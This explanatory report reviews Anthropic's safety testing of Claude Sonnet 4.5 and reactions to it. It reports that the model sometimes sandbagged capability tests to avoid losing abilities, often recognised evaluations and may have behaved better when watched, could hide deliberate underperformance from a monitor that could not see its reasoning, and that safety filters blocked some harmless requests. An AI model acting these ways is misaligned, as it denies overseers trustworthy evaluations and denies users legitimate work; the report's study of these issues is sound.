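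The next three rows come from a suite of tasks that mostly involve improving machine learning code. Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude model to beat the expert's fourfold speed-up on training a small language model. Its best run on the hardest version of a low-level code optimisation task also passed the threshold for the first time. Anthropic accepted that a few tasks in this suite could no longer rule anything out.

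That left the second suite, which uses scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on, and the staff survey. Seven researchers took part in the survey after spending more than two hours testing the model on their own work. None thought it could replace a junior researcher. Six estimated how much more productive it made them, with answers ranging from 15% to 100% and a median of 25%. Four of the seven attributed most of the gain to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rather than to improvements in the model since Opus 4.1.

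The survey's threshold was loose. Anthropic would have counted the result as a rule-out if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was under threefold. Three of the seven participants could have said yes without changing the outcome, even though that would have been alarming. The actual answers were far below the threshold. This conclusion is better supported than the one on biology because Anthropic set aside the tests that had stopped working and the remaining evidence was consistent.

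### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic returned to full testing with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, citing the model's strong results. The policy's time criterion also called for full testing, because Opus 4.5 came out just over six months after Opus 4. The biology testing included an ASL-4 virology uplift trial, expert red-teaming, and more red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models.

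The human trial with experts showed an improvement in Opus 4.5 that the automated tests had largely missed. On a range of biology tasks, Opus 4.5 did about as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, or slightly better. But in the trial it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, and participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors. If Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 the way it tested Sonnet 4.5, it would probably have seen only a small improvement.

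The same trial is reassuring about Sonnet 4.5 in hindsight. Even with help from Opus 4.5, a stronger model, the experts made errors that would have caused their protocols to fail, and Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 had not reached CBRN-4. Anthropic was more open about its doubts this time, writing that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. One reason was that it knew too little about state weapons programmes, partly because the information is restricted, and it had the same gap in its knowledge when it released Sonnet 4.5 in September.

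Opus 4.5 had also roughly reached the passing scores on the automated tests for AI R&D-4, so Anthropic relied more on a survey of 18 heavy users, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would meet the main extra requirement of AI R&D-4 without having to decide whether a model had reached that threshold. It published the first of these reports in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6.

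Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February 2026, got only a preliminary assessment, as Sonnet 4.5 had, but Anthropic had better grounds for limiting the testing. It found that Sonnet 4.6 scored at or below the level of Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, and it had already put Opus 4.6 through an uplift trial in creative biology. If a model is no more capable than one that has passed a fuller assessment, it is reasonable to apply that assessment's result to both. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had outscored both Opus models it was compared with on several tests, and the more recent of them, Opus 4.1, had not gone through human testing either.

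A week later Anthropic replaced the procedure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits the chapters on preliminary and comprehensive assessments, which contained the "notably more capable" test. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together, and the policy specifies when outsiders review them. The policy now covers safety levels, once its core, in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs", which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps.

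The rewrite also affected what happens when safeguards are not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

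Anthropic has continued to compare new models with stronger ones since the change. When it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it noted that the model did not advance the frontier set by its larger models. However, Anthropic now takes a position on the question it left open for Sonnet 4.5. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to new ones. It still applies ASL-3 protections.

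## How did researchers, critics, the press and users respond?

Almost nobody seems to have objected to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 protections. Researchers and journalists were far more interested in the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Critics of Anthropic's policy had made their main objections in May, when the company released Claude Opus 4, and two of those objections also apply to Sonnet 4.5. Users mostly experienced the decision through a filter that sometimes blocked harmless requests.

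### The ASL-3 decision

The day after the release, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reviewed the system card in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment* (2025). He wrote that the deployment "seems totally fine so long as we don't lose track". He added that the tests were mostly the same as for the previous release, so anyone who disliked the result should object to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the tests.

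Mowshowitz wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was "starting to creep into range" of several of the thresholds for ruling out ASL-4, and complained that Anthropic showed too little concern that a model might reach them within months. That was a good warning, since two months later Anthropic said it had ruled out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4.5 less clearly than it would like. But he was probably too easy on the tests, because he accepted that Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 for Sonnet 4.5 although half of the main biology tasks had produced no clear result.

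The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, came closest to criticising the decision directly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, eight outside experts graded eight AI companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall and a B for risk assessment, but the institute listed "the absence of a human uplift trial in its latest risk-assessment cycle" as a deterioration. This presumably referred to Sonnet 4.5, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, before Opus 4.5 came out with a new trial.

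A trial would not have changed the ASL-3 decision, because Anthropic applied those protections anyway, but it could have changed how confident the company was about ASL-4. The institute also recommended that Anthropic replace its loosely defined thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and bring in independent evaluators who are free to publish their findings.

The press paid little attention to the decision. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, repeated Anthropic's account of the safeguards but wrote that the company had trained the model "at AI Safety Level 3", which confuses the safeguards with the training. Headlines such as Engadget's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Anthropic's safest AI model yet* are also easy to misread, because "safest" fits the alignment results but not the model's ability in biology.

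### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use, which makes a good result hard to trust. (Cars, as Anthropic pointed out, do not have this problem in crash tests.)

Anthropic used an automated auditor, an AI model that plays the part of users, to put Sonnet 4.5 into hundreds of awkward situations. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because the situation looked suspicious. In one case, the simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then switching to the opposite one as soon as the model disagreed. After the third time, Sonnet 4.5 said it thought the user was testing it and would prefer honesty about what was happening. Anthropic got these results after adding a filter to remove the least plausible messages. Without the filter, the model's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25%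 higher.

Two outside organisations tested early versions of the model and saw the same thing:

| Tester | What it counted | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unprompted remarks about being in an evaluation | 16.6% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception | Unambiguous references to being tested | 58% | Not reported | 22% |

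The two rows are not comparable because the testers used different scenarios, and neither row shows how the model behaves in normal use. The institute warned that only the differences between models mean much. It also had just a week for testing after it received access on 22 September.

The institute also found that when its staff asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test or real use, the model did about as well as its predecessors. The new model may therefore have been more likely to mention tests without being much better at spotting them. That would be only partly reassuring, since it would mean that older models had often noticed tests without saying so. Anthropic conceded that earlier models might have recognised the fiction and "played along". Futurism's *Out of Alignment* said this remark called the older results into question.

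Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 used strategic deception in none of its tasks, while other models did so at rates as high as 12% on some tasks. But Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said after the release that he now adds a mental asterisk to every alignment score because "the model could have also just realized it's being evaluated, who knows".

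Anthropic agreed that its test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic, but denied that this undermined its overall conclusion. It argued that the model had behaved much the same in late training, in tests and in pilot use inside and outside the company. Most of the scenarios that made the model suspicious would also have seemed odd to a human reader, and many subtler ones raised no suspicion.

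Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. Researchers found patterns corresponding to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", which grew stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Transformer concluded that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model, but that nobody can be completely certain.

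Mowshowitz was less sure that Anthropic had contained the problem. Suppressing a model's suspicion may leave it unsure whether a situation is real rather than confident that it is. A model could behave well in tests, fairly well when unsure and badly when it knows nobody is checking, and Anthropic's experiment would not reveal the bad behaviour. He also disagreed with Anthropic about an earlier version of the model, which talked less about tests but reacted more strongly when researchers suppressed its awareness. Anthropic took this to mean that the model's behaviour had improved in ways that did not depend on awareness. Mowshowitz thought the earlier version might have been just as aware but less willing to mention it.

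This objection is hard to answer with a laboratory test, and the best evidence against it comes from real work. Anthropic's staff used versions of Sonnet 4.5 widely for programming before the release, and a monitor that covered about a tenth of the model's actions found no increase in concerning behaviour. Mowshowitz accepted this as strong evidence but wanted to know what precautions Anthropic had taken before letting staff use the model. Routine programming also gives a model few chances to show the behaviour that the stress tests were designed to detect.

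Anthropic and Apollo later became more cautious. In October, Anthropic declined to publish the full results of one set of tests for its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. Like Sonnet 4.5, Haiku had shown many signs of recognising the test scenarios, and the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. In a talk that month called *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), Hobbhahn put the rate of evaluation awareness in models like Sonnet 4.5 at 54% to 80%. By November, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), he thought traditional safety tests had become much less informative. He saw no clear fix, because training a model to stop mentioning tests might only hide the awareness.

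### Could awareness have distorted the weapons tests?

The UK institute explained in *Investigating models for misalignment* that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests have to find out what it will do when it has the opportunity. The weapons tests are capability tests. Recognising that a virology exam is a test does not help a model answer the questions, so knowing it was being tested would distort the CBRN results only if the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

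There is little sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed on its capability tests. Anthropic checked a small sample of the transcripts, partly by hand and partly with Sonnet 4, and found neither deception nor evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5 also set new records on the virology tasks, which would be unexpected if it were trying to look harmless. Where refusals interfered with the tests, Anthropic used helpful-only versions of the model.

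Even so, a helpful-only model could hold back without refusing. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes underperformed on purpose when the material it was given suggested that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability being tested. A model might underperform on a test of weapons knowledge for the same reason. A review of transcripts would also miss any unstated awareness of being tested, which Anthropic's own work showed can affect behaviour.

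In another, more reassuring experiment, Anthropic's researchers told models to underperform without alerting a weaker model that was monitoring them. Sonnet 4.5 could hide a substantial drop in performance only when the monitor could not see its reasoning. Mowshowitz still asked how anyone would know if a model was sandbagging on the hardest cybersecurity tests.

If Sonnet 4.5 did hide some ability in biology, that would strengthen the case for the ASL-3 protections Anthropic had already applied. It would also undermine Anthropic's conclusion that the model didn't need ASL-4 protections, since that conclusion depends on low scores reflecting the model's real ability.

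### Objections left over from May

Version 2.2 of the RSP had already drawn two complaints when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4. One was that it narrowed the insider category to leave out employees who can get access to the systems that process model weights. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in the discussion under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), called this a more significant retreat than the one the article described.

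Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly to this criticism. Controls on access to the weights still applied after the change, but the employees it excludes have the best opportunity to steal a model. The timing also looks bad, because the change narrowed the standard, making it easier to meet, just before the activation.

Lovely pointed out that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model although its policy at the time did not define ASL-4. In the first RSP, published in September 2023, the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article came out, the company added that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

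Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but posts in a personal capacity, went further and called the charge false. He cited the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds and noted that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both. He was right that the thresholds existed, though AI R&D-4 is a poor example because it requires only ASL-3 security. His reply does not answer Lovely's narrower complaint. The 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, which Anthropic was supposed to define before it trained an ASL-3 model. The current policy did not include them.

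One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had never determined that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. The same defence would also apply to Sonnet 4.5, but it is weak because the policy treated doubt about the threshold as enough. Still, it shows a drawback of precautionary decisions, which let a company use ASL-3 protections for months without ever admitting that it has reached the point at which its other promises take effect.

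Lovely also objected to how Anthropic had removed the promise. The company's main list of policy changes did not mention the removal, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did. The spokesperson disputed that the company could change its policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is a real check on hasty changes, but an internal one. Lovely credited Anthropic with following through on most of its commitments, and noted that it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment if it broke them.

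One commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to Mowshowitz's review, brought up the belief that Anthropic had once implied it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities forward. The commenter wasn't certain this had ever been a firm commitment, but regretted that Anthropic's employees had not answered the point in an earlier discussion.

Complaints about weakened promises have since extended to the whole industry. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments while their models became more powerful. Anthropic again received the highest grade, which was still a C+.

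### What users noticed

Anthropic warned in its launch post that the classifiers "might sometimes inadvertently flag normal content". It said it had cut these false alarms by half since May and by a factor of ten since it first described the classifiers. These ratios do not show how often a Sonnet 4.5 user could expect an interruption.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that, besides biology, the classifiers may also react to encoded data, to the long strings of characters that programmers use to identify versions of their code, and to very complicated instructions. All of these can look like attempts to disguise a request, but they are also common in programming, the main use for which Anthropic promoted the model.

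A user whose conversation hit the filter could edit the message or report the mistake instead of switching to Sonnet 4. For developers who had built Sonnet 4.5 into their own products, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* recommends writing software that detects a block, retries the request with Sonnet 4 and records what happened. Retrying with Sonnet 4 seemed less risky because the uplift trial in May had suggested that it was less able to help with a weapon. However, a scientist with a legitimate question gets an answer from a weaker model unless they ask the support team for the exemption that Anthropic gives to vetted customers.

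Biologists do not seem to have complained publicly about Sonnet 4.5. Complaints about later models are easier to find. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes users in 2026 whose work in computational structural biology, ordinary programming and cybersecurity teaching set off the filters. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that the company had deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier so it could release that model while refining the classifier. The lack of complaints in the few months after September 2025 may therefore mean that Sonnet 4.5's filters were fairly narrow, or only that few biologists relied on the model yet.

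People also judge filters by whether someone can get past them, but a single alarming answer is weak evidence that ASL-3 protections have failed, because they target extended help with CBRN weapons rather than single facts. In Anthropic's open-ended tests, for instance, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave potentially harmful explanations of how to make thermite, an incendiary mixture that has ordinary industrial uses and is not a CBRN weapon.
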